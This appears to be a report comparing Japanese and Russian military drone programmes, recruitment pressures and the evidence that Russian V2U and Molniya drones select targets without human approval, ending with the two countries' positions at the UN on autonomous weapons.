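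From 2021 the Kronshtadt company promoted a large combat drone that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones, but there is no public evidence that it fielded the swarm. Its Orion drone lacked the computing hardware for advanced AI, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Kronshtadt fits Adamsky's picture of ambitious theory and slow fielding, but the Molniya drone doesn't, because workshops built it first and the state followed.

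Volunteers also changed how Russia trains drone operators. Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, opened drone schools in about twenty cities and offered courses of two to three months. Some contract soldiers get only three weeks of training in total before combat. In August 2025 the project began working with the arms maker Kalashnikov to choose independent designs to produce in larger numbers, which gave workshops another way into the official industry.

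In August 2024 Russia's Defence Ministry set up Rubicon, a combat unit and training centre that absorbed experienced volunteer formations. Its operators hunt Ukrainian drones, attack the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian crews depend on, and teach other units at the front. In December 2024 Defence Minister Belousov announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and the ministry formally established it in 2025 with Rubicon as its leading unit. The branch brings together command, training, doctrine and new technology, and may get its own academy as early as 2027.

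The new branch's strength so far is its skilled operators rather than autonomy. It could spread autonomous drones quickly if commanders wanted them, because instructors who fight at the front can pass on new equipment and tactics within weeks. The timing suggests that wartime need drove these changes. Russia feared NATO long before 2022, but the drone schools, workshops and new branch all appeared during the war.

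### Foreign chips and borrowed models

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons, which had more than 5,350 components by January 2026. Bondar selected the drone parts that could support AI on board, which left 705 processors, memory units and sensors. She sorted these by where each manufacturer has its headquarters.

| Component | Number | American companies | Other large shares |
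|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | Just under 57% | Switzerland over 20%, the Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory | 122 | About 69% | Not given |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% | China about 16%, Japan just over 15%, the Netherlands just under 14% |

American companies account for about 56% of the total and Chinese companies for less than 9%. Japanese companies made roughly eighteen of the sensors, even though Japan takes part in the sanctions on Russia.

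The count is a better measure of where components are designed than of how Russia gets them. An American company may have its chips made in Asia, and a trader in Hong Kong may sell them. The count excludes motors and batteries, which are Chinese in the V2U. The database also depends on which wrecks Ukrainian specialists recover and examine, so a rare drone that interests them may supply more entries than a common one. Bondar includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so the total of 705 components does not show how many are used for autonomy.

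Sanctions have rerouted Russia's supply of restricted technology more than they have stopped it. Direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. By 2024 India was reportedly the second-largest supplier, with exports that included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. Indian companies could export these legally because India had not joined the sanctions.

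Sanctions on Russia have favoured simple designs. The builders of the Molniya drone chose civilian parts partly because these are hard to restrict and easy to replace. The drone maker Kronshtadt was more exposed to sanctions because it had long development cycles and needed foreign parts. The component count gives one total and no delivery dates, so it cannot be used to tell whether Russia fields autonomous weapons faster when more chips arrive.

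Software is even harder to control. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, and export controls cannot remove copies already on Russian servers. Russian organizations build government and military applications on Western models such as Llama and Mistral and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

These are mainly language models, suited to documents and planning. Drones need smaller programs that recognize images, and Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses the publicly available YOLOv5. Russia can therefore make drones that can recognize vehicles even if it doesn't lead the world in AI, as long as it can still obtain the small computers needed to run the program.

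### Comparing quantities and judging intentions

Few of the Japanese and Russian figures measure the same thing.

| Measure | Japan | Russia | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones per year | 10,400 on average from fiscal 2027, in a draft plan | Over 1.5 million supplied in 2024, according to Putin | Only for scale: Japan's figure is a peacetime plan for all unmanned systems, Russia's is wartime supply |
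| Share of defence spending | 3.4% of buildup contracts in 2026 | Not public | No |
| Price of a cheap drone | About $2,400 for a training model | $300 to $5,000 for a Molniya | Roughly, but the equipment differs |
| Computing | ¥67.6 billion for a ministry cloud in 2026 | 1 exaflop for the whole country by 2030 | No |

Japan's draft five-year plan includes 52,000 small drones. At the rate Putin gave, the Russian army would receive that many in thirteen days. The war accounts for much of this gap, because Russian units have to replace the drones they lose every day. The gap is weak evidence of either country's attitude to letting machines make decisions, since human operators may steer all of these drones to their targets.

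Equipment reveals more about how much a military delegates to a weapon when it rules out one kind of use. Later V2Us have no modem, which matters a great deal because a drone without a receiver can't wait for approval once it is in the air. At the other extreme, a drone can't select targets by type if it has no software to recognize them. Most drones fall between these cases, and only their software settings would show how much is delegated.

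The Molniya shows that the Russian state will buy large numbers of drones that finish an attack alone after a person has chosen the target. The V2U is more autonomous, but no public production figure shows whether it is a large programme or an experiment. Japan's budgets show that it is increasingly willing to buy attack drones, including ones for use against people. They don't show a decision to let the drones select targets, but they don't rule it out either.

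## Population and recruitment figures

Japan's Self-Defense Forces ended fiscal 2025 with 217,701 people in uniform, about 29,000 short of their authorised strength. Russia's army signed up more than 400,000 contract soldiers in 2025 and, by British estimates, had about as many killed and wounded. Japanese officials openly cite the shortage of people as a reason for buying machines. That motive is harder to find in Russia, and the way the Russian army fights seems to contradict it.

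### Japan's pool of recruits

The Self-Defense Forces recruit people aged 18 to 32. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Challenges in Reinforcing the Human Resource Base of the SDF* (2026), Japan had 17.32 million people in this age range in fiscal 2024 and will have about 15.47 million in 2035 and 12.77 million in 2045, a fall of 26% from 2024. The ministry already widened the pool in 2018 by raising the upper age limit from 26 to 32, but the wider group in 2024 was still slightly smaller than the 17.43 million people aged 18 to 26 in 1994.

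Japan's low birth rate only partly explains the Self-Defense Forces' shortage of recruits. Between fiscal 2014 and 2024 the number of applicants fell by 42%, to 61,742, much faster than the population is shrinking. Over the same period, the number of jobs available per school-leaver seeking work rose from 1.28 to 3.7. The low birth rate contributes to that as well, because employers are competing for the same small year groups.

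*Akahata* (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, blames much of the decline in recruitment on defence policy, especially the 2015 law that let Japan fight alongside partners and the 2022 decision to acquire weapons that can strike enemy territory. The party opposes both measures, and the job market explains the decline at least as well. If *Akahata* is even partly right, antimilitarism may be making soldiers harder to find and so pushing Japan towards machines.

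The Self-Defense Forces' shortages are worst in the lowest ranks. According to *Akahata*'s figures, which come from defence ministry documents, the forces had filled 97.5% of sergeants' posts but only 57.8% of privates' posts. In a mechanical projection, the ministry estimates that the whole force will shrink from about 220,000 to 180,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2045. The force would shrink faster than the pool of recruits because large older year groups keep retiring while the intake falls. The projection leaves out the effect of better pay, so the actual decline may be smaller.

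### Pay rises and empty posts

Japan's Self-Defense Forces recruited 9,959 people in fiscal 2023, 51% of a target that the government had just raised from 11,758 to 19,598, according to *Japan’s Self-Defense Force Recruitment Falls Far Short of 2023 Target*. In 2025 they recruited 11,177, about 75% of the plan. Much of the increase in the percentage comes from a smaller plan, of about 15,000. The 2025 intake would have been 57% of the 2023 target.

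In the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026* (2026), Shinjiro Koizumi credited better pay and living conditions for a 14.9% rise in hiring. Resignations fell by about 1,000, to 4,600. A typical 20-year-old private now earns about ¥4.51 million a year before some allowances, ¥1.23 million more than three years earlier. In fiscal 2027 the ministry plans to revise the Self-Defense Forces' salary scale independently for the first time since the forces were founded.

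The force shrank by roughly 2,500 people in fiscal 2025. If hiring and resignations had stayed at their 2024 levels, it would have shrunk by about 5,000, so the measures may have halved the loss, though one year of data is weak evidence. Applicants through the two main entry routes for the lower ranks rose by only about 1,330, while recruits rose by about 1,310. Better pay may have persuaded more successful candidates to enlist, or recruiters may have become less selective.

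The ministry does not expect pay to close the gap. Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Cut GSDF Personnel by 10,000 in 10 Years* (2026) that officials have drafted a plan to reduce the army's authorised strength to 139,000 and want to use AI to make the smaller force more efficient. In March 2026 the army had filled 86.5% of its posts, or roughly 129,000 of 149,000. The new ceiling would still be about 10,000 above that number, so the plan mostly removes vacant posts. Lianhe Zaobao (2026), a Singapore newspaper, quotes a ruling-party legislator who thinks it unreasonable to abolish posts merely because they are empty and would rather raise pay.

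Taipei Times (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to recruit more women, raising their share of the forces from 9% to 13% by March 2036. At the forces' present size, that would mean about 8,700 more women.

### The reasons officials give

In its February 2026 paper on personnel, the ministry argues that recruitment and retention alone will not be enough, and that it must "vigorously promote" unmanned equipment and automate existing equipment. It also wants to reorganise units and contract work out. This is direct evidence that population influences what Japan buys, although the ministry has an interest in making the argument because it wants a bigger budget.

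Most of the examples are about labour. *Defense of Japan 2026* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2026) cites the ageing population and tight budgets as reasons to rethink equipment. It lists several projects, including an uncrewed amphibious vehicle, in development since 2024, that will replace a driver by carrying supplies ashore and acting autonomously on the way, but will not choose targets.

For drones in general, officials put other reasons before staffing. Japan's Ministry of Defense says in its fiscal 2027 budget request that it wants unmanned systems to limit human losses and gain a cost advantage, and then adds that they will replace functions of crewed equipment. Only the last reason is clearly about staffing. Lianhe Zaobao also reports that the forces want drones both to lighten the workload and to reduce casualties. Saving labour and saving lives can require different purchases. A supply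 robot on a quiet base saves labour but few lives, while an attack drone with a crew of three may save lives but use more labour than a rifleman.

Analysts also make the argument from population. Brookings' *The personnel base of the Japan Self-Defense Forces*, written in a personal capacity, makes five proposals for the air force. They include replacing some crewed aircraft with unmanned ones and using technology to guard bases, but also training people for several jobs and operating trainer aircraft more efficiently. None of the five calls for letting weapons choose their targets. Neither the ministry's personnel paper nor its white paper argues that a shortage of soldiers requires autonomous targeting, so anyone who attributes it to Japan's birth rate is inferring the link.

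### Saving crew without delegating the attack

Japan's navy has saved labour on its newest frigates while keeping people in control of the weapons. A Mogami-class frigate, a type that entered service in 2022, sails with about 90 people, compared with about 220 on an Asagiri-class destroyer of similar size from the late 1980s. The designers of the Mogami class put the controls for the engines, navigation, damage control, sensors and weapons in one room, so a few sailors can watch over systems that used to need separate teams.

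The saving across a fleet depends on what the new ships replace and how the navy crews them.

| Twelve Mogami-class frigates, about 90 people per crew | Sailors saved |
|---|---|
| In place of twelve Asagiri-class destroyers, about 220 each | 1,560 |
| In place of six Asagiris and six smaller Abukuma-class ships, about 120 each | 960 |
| In place of twelve Asagiris, with four crews for every three frigates | 1,200 |

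The last row matters because rotating crews uses up some of the saving, though it lets a ship spend more time at sea while its sailors rest. Even 1,560 sailors would cover only about 5% of the Self-Defense Forces' shortfall. Each new ship saves a lot of labour, but most of the unfilled posts are not for sailors, and infantry work cannot be centralised in one control room as a ship's work can.

The older Asagiri-class destroyers carry the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that in automatic mode detects an incoming missile, selects it and fires. The Mogami class has SeaRAM, a missile launcher that can do the same. Japan cut the crew by about 130 between the two classes without needing to delegate any new targeting decisions to weapons.

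Much of the work around an attack drone can also be automated without removing human approval of the attack. Suppose a crew spends 30 minutes preparing and launching the drone, 20 minutes flying it to the target and 30 seconds deciding whether to attack. Software that takes over the flight but still asks for approval saves almost 20 minutes. Removing the approval as well saves only another 30 seconds. Removing approval matters more if ten drones arrive together, since one operator would need five minutes to approve ten attacks, or if jamming prevents the operator from answering. In those cases the pressure to delegate comes from speed or lost communications, and it would exist even in a country with plenty of recruits.

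### Russia's young people, workers and bonuses

Russia recorded about 1.22 million births in 2024, close to the post-Soviet low of 1.21 million in 1999. In 2025 its statistics agency stopped publishing monthly figures for births and deaths. The number of Russians of recruiting age is rising for now, because births rose for most of the period from 1999 to 2014, when they reached 1.94 million. Going by births alone, about 21 million Russians are between 18 and 32 in 2026, and about 26 million will be in 2035. Emigration and war deaths will reduce both numbers, and the total will fall again as the small year groups of the 2020s reach recruiting age.

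Japan expects its pool of young adults to shrink by 11% between 2024 and 2035. Russian planners looking ten years ahead have less reason than Japanese planners to design an army around a shortage of young adults. This weakens any explanation based on both countries facing the same decline.

Russia is short of workers. Unemployment was a little over 2% in 2025, and the labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, said that the economy would need 10.9 million more people by 2030, nearly all to replace retiring workers. The army and arms factories compete for the same men. Putin raised the authorised number of military personnel to 1.5 million, effective December 2024, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies put the actual number at around 1.1 million.

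Russia relies mainly on contract soldiers to fight in Ukraine. Putin said that more than 430,000 people had signed up in 2024, and Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of the Security Council, put the 2025 total at over 420,000. Both men had reason to make recruitment look healthy. The economist Janis Kluge estimates recruitment from Russian budget spending on signing bonuses, which provides a partial check on their figures. Russia also drafts conscripts, who cost much less, but the government has mostly kept them out of the fighting in Ukraine.

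Russia has steeply raised what it pays volunteers to enlist. In August 2024 Putin increased the federal signing bonus from 195,000 to 400,000 rubles, and regions add their own bonuses. Moscow offered 1.9 million rubles that summer and advertised total first-year pay of up to 5.2 million, about five times the average annual wage in Russia.

### Counting Russian casualties

Russia's Defence Ministry last published a death toll in September 2022, when it admitted to 5,937 dead. Later estimates come from CSIS, Ukraine's General Staff and Mediazona, an independent Russian news site that works with the BBC's Russian service and Meduza.

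| Source | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mediazona and the BBC | Names from obituaries, social media and graves | Over 150,000 dead by the end of 2025 |
| Mediazona and Meduza | Unusual rise in inheritance cases for men who died | About 220,000 dead by late summer 2025 |
| CSIS | Government estimates, published data and interviews | Up to 325,000 dead, and 1.2 million casualties in all, by December 2025 |
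| Ukraine's General Staff | Daily reports from its own forces | About 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025 |

The list of names is a minimum, because many deaths leave no public trace. The BBC estimates that it covers 45–65% of the true number, which would mean roughly 230,000 to 330,000 dead. The inheritance records, a largely separate source, give a total near the bottom of that range, so a figure in the low hundreds of thousands is fairly secure. The number of wounded is much less certain, because the wounded leave no graves or inheritance cases, and a soldier who returns to the front may be wounded again and counted twice. Ukraine's government also has an interest in a high count.

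### The main difficulty and the best reply

Britain's Ministry of Defence estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025, a year in which Russia's army took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory. Many of them were lost in assaults in which commanders repeatedly sent small groups of infantry forward, often on foot or on motorcycles, under constant drone attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russia automates because it has come to value scarce manpower more highly. Despite a labour shortage at home, the army accepted heavy losses as long as new soldiers replaced them at about the same rate.

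One reason may be that the officer who orders an assault doesn't pay for the men. Their bonuses come from federal and regional budgets, and his superiors judge him by the ground he takes. Battalion commanders can also see a steady supply of men even when the country as a whole is short of people. Many of the volunteers are men in their thirties and forties from poorer regions, whose deaths cause the government less political trouble than the deaths of conscripts would.

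The finance ministry does notice what soldiers cost, even if the commander doesn't. High losses also raise the cost per month of service, which the advertised bonus doesn't show. A volunteer who receives 2 million rubles for signing and 210,000 a month costs about 293,000 rubles a month if he serves for two years. If he is killed or disabled after six months, he has cost about 543,000 a month, not counting any compensation to him or his family. The 5.2 million rubles that Moscow offered volunteers for their first year would buy about 200 of the cheapest Molniya attack drones, or about 12 of the most expensive.

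Those figures give officials good reason to replace some infantry with machines. But the machines can be remotely controlled, so cost favours drones that need less supervision only when trained operators are also scarce. Russian officials have mainly justified military robots as a way to save lives, so the idea that they want to save labour is an inference from prices. Several regions, including Tatarstan, cut their recruitment bonuses sharply in late 2025, which allows a rough test. If Russia kept adding autonomy to its drones just as quickly after recruits became cheaper there, the need to attack through jamming would explain the autonomy better than the cost of soldiers. Ukraine and South Korea, where soldiers are scarcer, allow a further check.

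## Autonomous drones observed in the war in Ukraine

In October and November 2025, Ukrainian specialists recovered Russian V2U attack drones that had no modem or other radio link. These drones are the best public evidence that Russia has used an autonomous weapon system. However, most of that evidence comes from Ukrainian military intelligence and a single Ukrainian radio specialist. A V2U that the radio specialist photographed in February 2026 had a modem again.

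### How outsiders work out what a drone decides

Wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could not have done than of what it did. A drone without a receiver cannot take orders in flight, whatever its makers claim. But a small computer that is powerful enough to choose a target can also just follow one that an operator has marked, so finding the computer shows only that autonomy was possible. Investigators can learn more if they can read the drone's memory, which may contain the list of objects the software looks for. Because drones that work destroy themselves, investigators mostly examine those that crashed, failed to explode or were brought down by air defences, and these may not be typical.

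Analysts also use video of a drone's flight to judge whether a person or software is steering it. ZALA, which makes the Lancet loitering munition, said the Lancet had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like a human operator's. Armies also choose which videos to publish. Intercepted video avoids that problem. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* describes how the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov used it to identify automatic lock-on in Molniya drones. But a drone that transmits nothing leaves no video to intercept, so this method is least useful for the most autonomous weapons.

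Interviews can show what the operator does. One Lancet operator described switching on an aid called "Ira" in the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job". He can say which button he pressed and when, but probably not how the software works. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, a program that ZALA offers for civilian work such as monitoring energy infrastructure and finding fires.

Developers and officers often have reason to exaggerate. In *Командир Балу*, RT (2026) quotes a Russian drone commander who says his side's AI drones pick out Ukrainian uniforms. If he is right, the software is recognising people as targets, but that would not show whether an operator approves each attack. He also had reason to frighten Ukrainian soldiers, and Ukrainian officials have reason to stress the danger because they need foreign help against it.

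### What analysts found in the V2U

The V2U is a small propeller drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings on it in June 2025. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that the agency stated outright that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, but used "probably" or "presumably" when describing parts of its navigation. The agency also found that an operator could fly the drone by video over a mobile phone network.

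The table combines that account with later reports. The early dates come from Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

| Date | What observers reported | Could an operator control it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cadets showed the drone at a public event in Kazan | Unknown |
| February 2025 | First known use in combat, in the Sumy region | Unknown |
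| May 2025 | Seven drones attacked near a market in Velykyi Burluk | Possibly |
| June–July 2025 | Recovered drones had mobile network modems | Yes, with coverage |
| October–November 2025 | Recovered drones had no modem | No |
| February 2026 | A V2U had a modem that relays signals between drones | Yes, within the network |

According to Beskrestnov, V2Us attacked Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a nearby market. He says the drones formed a circle, recognised one another by the colours painted on their wings, and dived. CSIS adds that they had left a planned mission to do so, and treats the attack as evidence of a group decision. It calls the idea that the drones coordinate by sight "inferential".

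This evidence is weakened by the fact that drones recovered in the two months after the May attack had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group. Versions of the V2U without modems are much better evidence of attacks without human approval, but the reports about them do not describe a particular attack in similar detail.

The case that the V2U is an autonomous weapon system depends on its having both no modem and software that recognises targets. The missing modem is not enough by itself, because a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates may also have no receiver, and it is not an autonomous weapon system. The V2U's YOLOv5 program is designed to label objects in a picture, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". The difference matters for civilians because software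 that assigns labels could at least try to tell an army truck from a bus, while software that follows any moving shape could not.

Even good labels might not have protected the people in Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to distinguish military from civilian targets, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them. The first would be a technical error and the second a human decision made before launch, but nobody outside Russia has shown which it was.

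The number of casualties is also uncertain. CSIS refers to civilian casualties from the V2U but gives no figure. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the attacks on market crowds as harm to people but also gives no count. "Casualties" includes the injured, so these accounts do not establish that a V2U has killed a civilian.

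In April 2026 CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It gave three reasons: recovered drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, their computers could run recognition software, and they appeared to choose targets and act in groups. CSIS interviewed Ukrainian military personnel and checked its technical interpretations with foreign experts, but for the V2U it links mainly to Ukrainian intelligence, Ukrainian news sites, videos and a post by Beskrestnov.

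Beskrestnov is also the source for many of the news reports. He estimated how many V2Us Russia was launching, described the Velykyi Burluk attack and, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, reported that at least three drones had no modem. Outlets that repeat his claims do not independently confirm them. He is well informed because he has handled recovered drones, but he also advises the Ukrainian government. "Likely" is about the right level of confidence for the drones of late 2025.

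The modem of February 2026 complicates the idea that Russia is steadily removing people from the process. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* explains that each drone with the modem relays signals to others, so an operator can control distant drones in real time. According to UNITED24 Media, Russian forces are using the modems to bring different types of drone into a single control network. This preference for central control is what one would expect from Adamsky's work on Soviet officers. The modem suggests that at least some Russian units wanted a link to their drones when they could keep one working, but it does not prove that an operator approves attacks, since a drone could also use it to send back pictures.

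### Comparing the two assessments

In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, Stepanenko (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning "at scale" by early June 2025. She also describes a Russian drone that matches the V2U, down to its coloured wings, and reports that it selects targets without an operator's final approval. Her conclusion and the one CSIS reached ten months later can both be right, although they appear to conflict, because CSIS asked whether Russia had used such a weapon at all and Stepanenko asked whether it was common.

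Stepanenko reports 30 to 50 launches of this drone a day, in test groups of two to six. Whether that counts as "at scale" depends on the comparison, since it is about 1% of the daily supply of first-person-view drones that Putin claimed for 2024 but more than twice the rate of Lancet launches in September 2025.

The two think tanks also use terms differently. Stepanenko does not consider drones that follow a marked target fully AI-enabled, because a person still has to identify the target. CSIS counts the Molniya's target-following as AI in mass use. The difference may also reflect timing, since Russia's large launches of the Molniya-2 came after Stepanenko wrote. The drones that both discuss are not autonomous weapons.

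Stepanenko and CSIS disagree about the Russian state's role in drone development. Stepanenko expected government control over volunteer developers to slow their work, and reported that a state drone centre at the Sudoplatov battalion had produced cheap drones that were easy to jam. CSIS views the state's role more favourably, citing state-funded growth in Molniya production. That growth is weaker evidence about whether central control slows invention, because volunteers had already designed the drone.

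Stepanenko's evidence is about the Lancet-3, a different kind of weapon, and covers an earlier period. In a video published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An operator had chosen the target, so the Lancet's failure was in following it. Other reports described faults in the same lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024.

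The errors still matter for autonomous drones, which have to find a target and then follow it. If software chooses a valid military target 90% of the time and then stays on it 80% of the time, it will complete only 72% of attacks as intended. Better recognition cannot make up for poor tracking, and a drone that turns away from a tank may hit something its software never selected. But the Lancet's problems in early 2024 are not evidence of how well a V2U worked almost two years later.

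### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The most important new evidence since the CSIS study comes from the city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Molniya drone flying toward a gas station hit a wall and exploded on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had sent the drone to the station, where it was to choose its exact target, probably a propane tank. The mass-produced Molniyas, by contrast, only follow a marked target.

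Investigators had several kinds of evidence of autonomy. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and a group of about six flew without transmitting. Ukrainian officials found pictures of the terrain in the computer's memory, along with code that showed which objects the software had been trained to recognise. Bondar, of CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia computer was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems better proof, because such a computer has other uses.

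The New York Times photographed computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers also have to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about the code.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. This is consistent with her earlier reference to casualties from the V2U if those people were injured, not killed. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, suggests that it may also be the first time Russia used a drone that could select and attack a target using only its own AI. That is doubtful, given the earlier V2Us without modems.

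It is also debatable whether this was an autonomous weapon system. Under the Geneva working definition, the answer depends on whether the specific target was the gas station, which operators chose, or a particular tank, which the drone was to choose. The V2U fits the definition more clearly if it searches an area for vehicles that nobody has chosen in advance.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that three people died because the drone failed to get around a building. The strike is therefore poor evidence that its software confused civilians with soldiers. The drone had apparently been trained to find propane tanks, and it was sent to a gas station in a city. With perfect recognition, it would have hit the tanks, possibly with worse results.

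The number of such drones is unclear. Ukrainian officials described tests that began in May 2026. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Buyanova (2026) reported in *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* that Beskrestnov believed Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia in large numbers. Defenders could see several waves of drones over one city as mass use even if the Russian army was still testing them.

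### Geran drones and cruise missiles

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that usually flies to coordinates set before launch. The evidence that any Geran chooses its own target is weaker than the evidence that the V2U does. In 2025 a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, said that a new Shahed variant, the MS001, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

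Another Ukrainian account, in UNITED24 Media, compares the machine vision of an AI-equipped Shahed to the seeker in a missile's nose, which guides the missile in the last part of its flight. The two descriptions could refer to the same equipment. If planners choose a power station and the software only helps the drone hit a particular transformer there, the general's word "decides" overstates what the software does.

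Analysis of the newer Geran-5 does not show whether a person or software chooses its target. Ukrainian intelligence counted 93 foreign electronic components in it and classed it as a small cruise missile, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. In August 2026 the same intelligence service reported an Nvidia computer in a new cruise missile, the S-71M, but this shows only that the missile could run software that chooses targets.

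*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock onto targets automatically and continue after losing contact with an operator. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for a separate claim that some new drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose targets. News reports often combine the two claims, but the first has much more public evidence. Drones in the Geran family may be able to select targets independently, but this is unproven.

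### Why jamming rewards autonomy

Radio signals weaken with distance. If an operator is 20 kilometres from a drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre from it, the jammer's signal is about 400 times stronger at the drone over open ground. A drone approaching a defended target therefore tends to lose contact with its operator just before the attack.

Software that follows a marked target overcomes jamming only if the operator can mark the target before the link fails. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. If jamming cuts the link two kilometres from the target, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour needs another 90 seconds to come within 500 metres. The operator cannot mark a target in time, so the drone must fly to a place chosen earlier or find a target itself. Jamming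 at that range therefore gives an army a reason to automate target selection as well as steering.

A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect by radio, and its crew does not reveal its own position by sending signals. Crews on both sides have become prime targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. At that rate, an army that needed ten drones to hit a target would need about three. The estimate covers only navigation, so it does not show how much an army gains by also letting the drone choose the target.

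Jamming explains the V2U better than a shortage of soldiers does. The drone first appeared in combat in 2025, after years of heavy jamming, and Ukrainian intelligence suspected that the jamming had led its designers to give up on satellite navigation. But no public data show whether the V2U is used more where jamming is stronger. If Russian units used autonomous drones just as often where radio links worked well, jamming would be a weaker explanation.

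### Fibre-optic drones and operators who target civilians

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries pictures to the operator and commands to the drone, so radio jamming cannot break the connection. The operator can watch until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears. Russian forces began using these drones to significant effect in mid-2024. Stepanenko thinks Russian developers turned to them partly because they did not want to wait for machine vision to mature.

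Fibre-optic drones let an army keep human control despite jamming, but the cable adds weight and reduces the explosive charge and flight time. Each drone also needs an operator throughout the attack, so six attacking at once need six operators. Autonomy is therefore most attractive for long flights and large groups. The Lieber Institute reports that fibre-optic drones first reached the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026, so autonomy's advantage at longer distances may be shrinking.

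The operator's control has not protected Ukrainian civilians. Russian forces have hunted them with these drones too. The Lieber Institute reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120% rise in total casualties from 2024. UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations describe deliberate attacks on civilians as widespread and systematic.

The Institute for the Study of War also cites Beskrestnov as reporting that an unnamed medical facility near the city of Pokrovsk attributed 70% of injuries among soldiers and civilians to first-person-view drones along highways. The figure measures the harm such drones do in one area, but not civilians' share of it or how many attacks were unlawful.

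These figures show that many civilians are harmed for reasons that better software would not remove. A commander who wants to attack civilians can order an operator to do it or give a drone a list of civilian objects to find. Human control gives a person the chance to refuse, but it makes a difference only if that person is willing to refuse or fears punishment for not refusing. The figures do not refute the argument, which Russian diplomats also make, that better software could reduce mistakes. Nor do they show that autonomous drones are safer, because armies have launched far more operator-controlled drones and nobody has published the number of attacks by each kind.

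### Japan's lack of a comparable record

Japan has no comparable combat record, so war has not tested its restraint. Russia's record shows that stated restraint may not last in war, since the V2U's first known combat use came eighteen months after Osadchuk, the Russian defence official, promised that AI would never have the right to use weapons.

Japan would not necessarily do the same. It has a published review process that Russia lacks, and it could buy fibre-optic drones or accept that some drones will fail. But its planned drones would attack ships far from shore, where a cable is least practical and an enemy would try to cut radio links. If Japanese commanders lost most of their drones to jamming, they would have the same military reason as Russian commanders to let the rest choose their own targets.

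## Statements and votes at the United Nations

Russia has voted against every UN resolution on autonomous weapons since the first in 2023. Japan has voted for most of them, but in its own papers it asks for "effective rules" and not for a treaty. When the parties to the CCW met in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, Russian diplomats refused to accept the text until the word "negotiate" was removed. The documents published so far do not show what Japan wanted.

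### How Russia defines the weapon

In its 2024 contribution to a UN report, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". It also insisted that a definition must not be based on a weapon's functions alone.

Ordnance usually means munitions such as shells, bombs and missiles. The V2U is a loitering munition, which destroys itself on its target as a missile does, so a Russian diplomat could argue that it is ordnance and falls outside the definition, however it finds its targets. The word "any" narrows the definition further, because somebody loads the V2U's route and launches it, and that could count as involvement. Russia could therefore accept everything Ukrainian specialists found in the wreckage and still deny having used an autonomous weapon.

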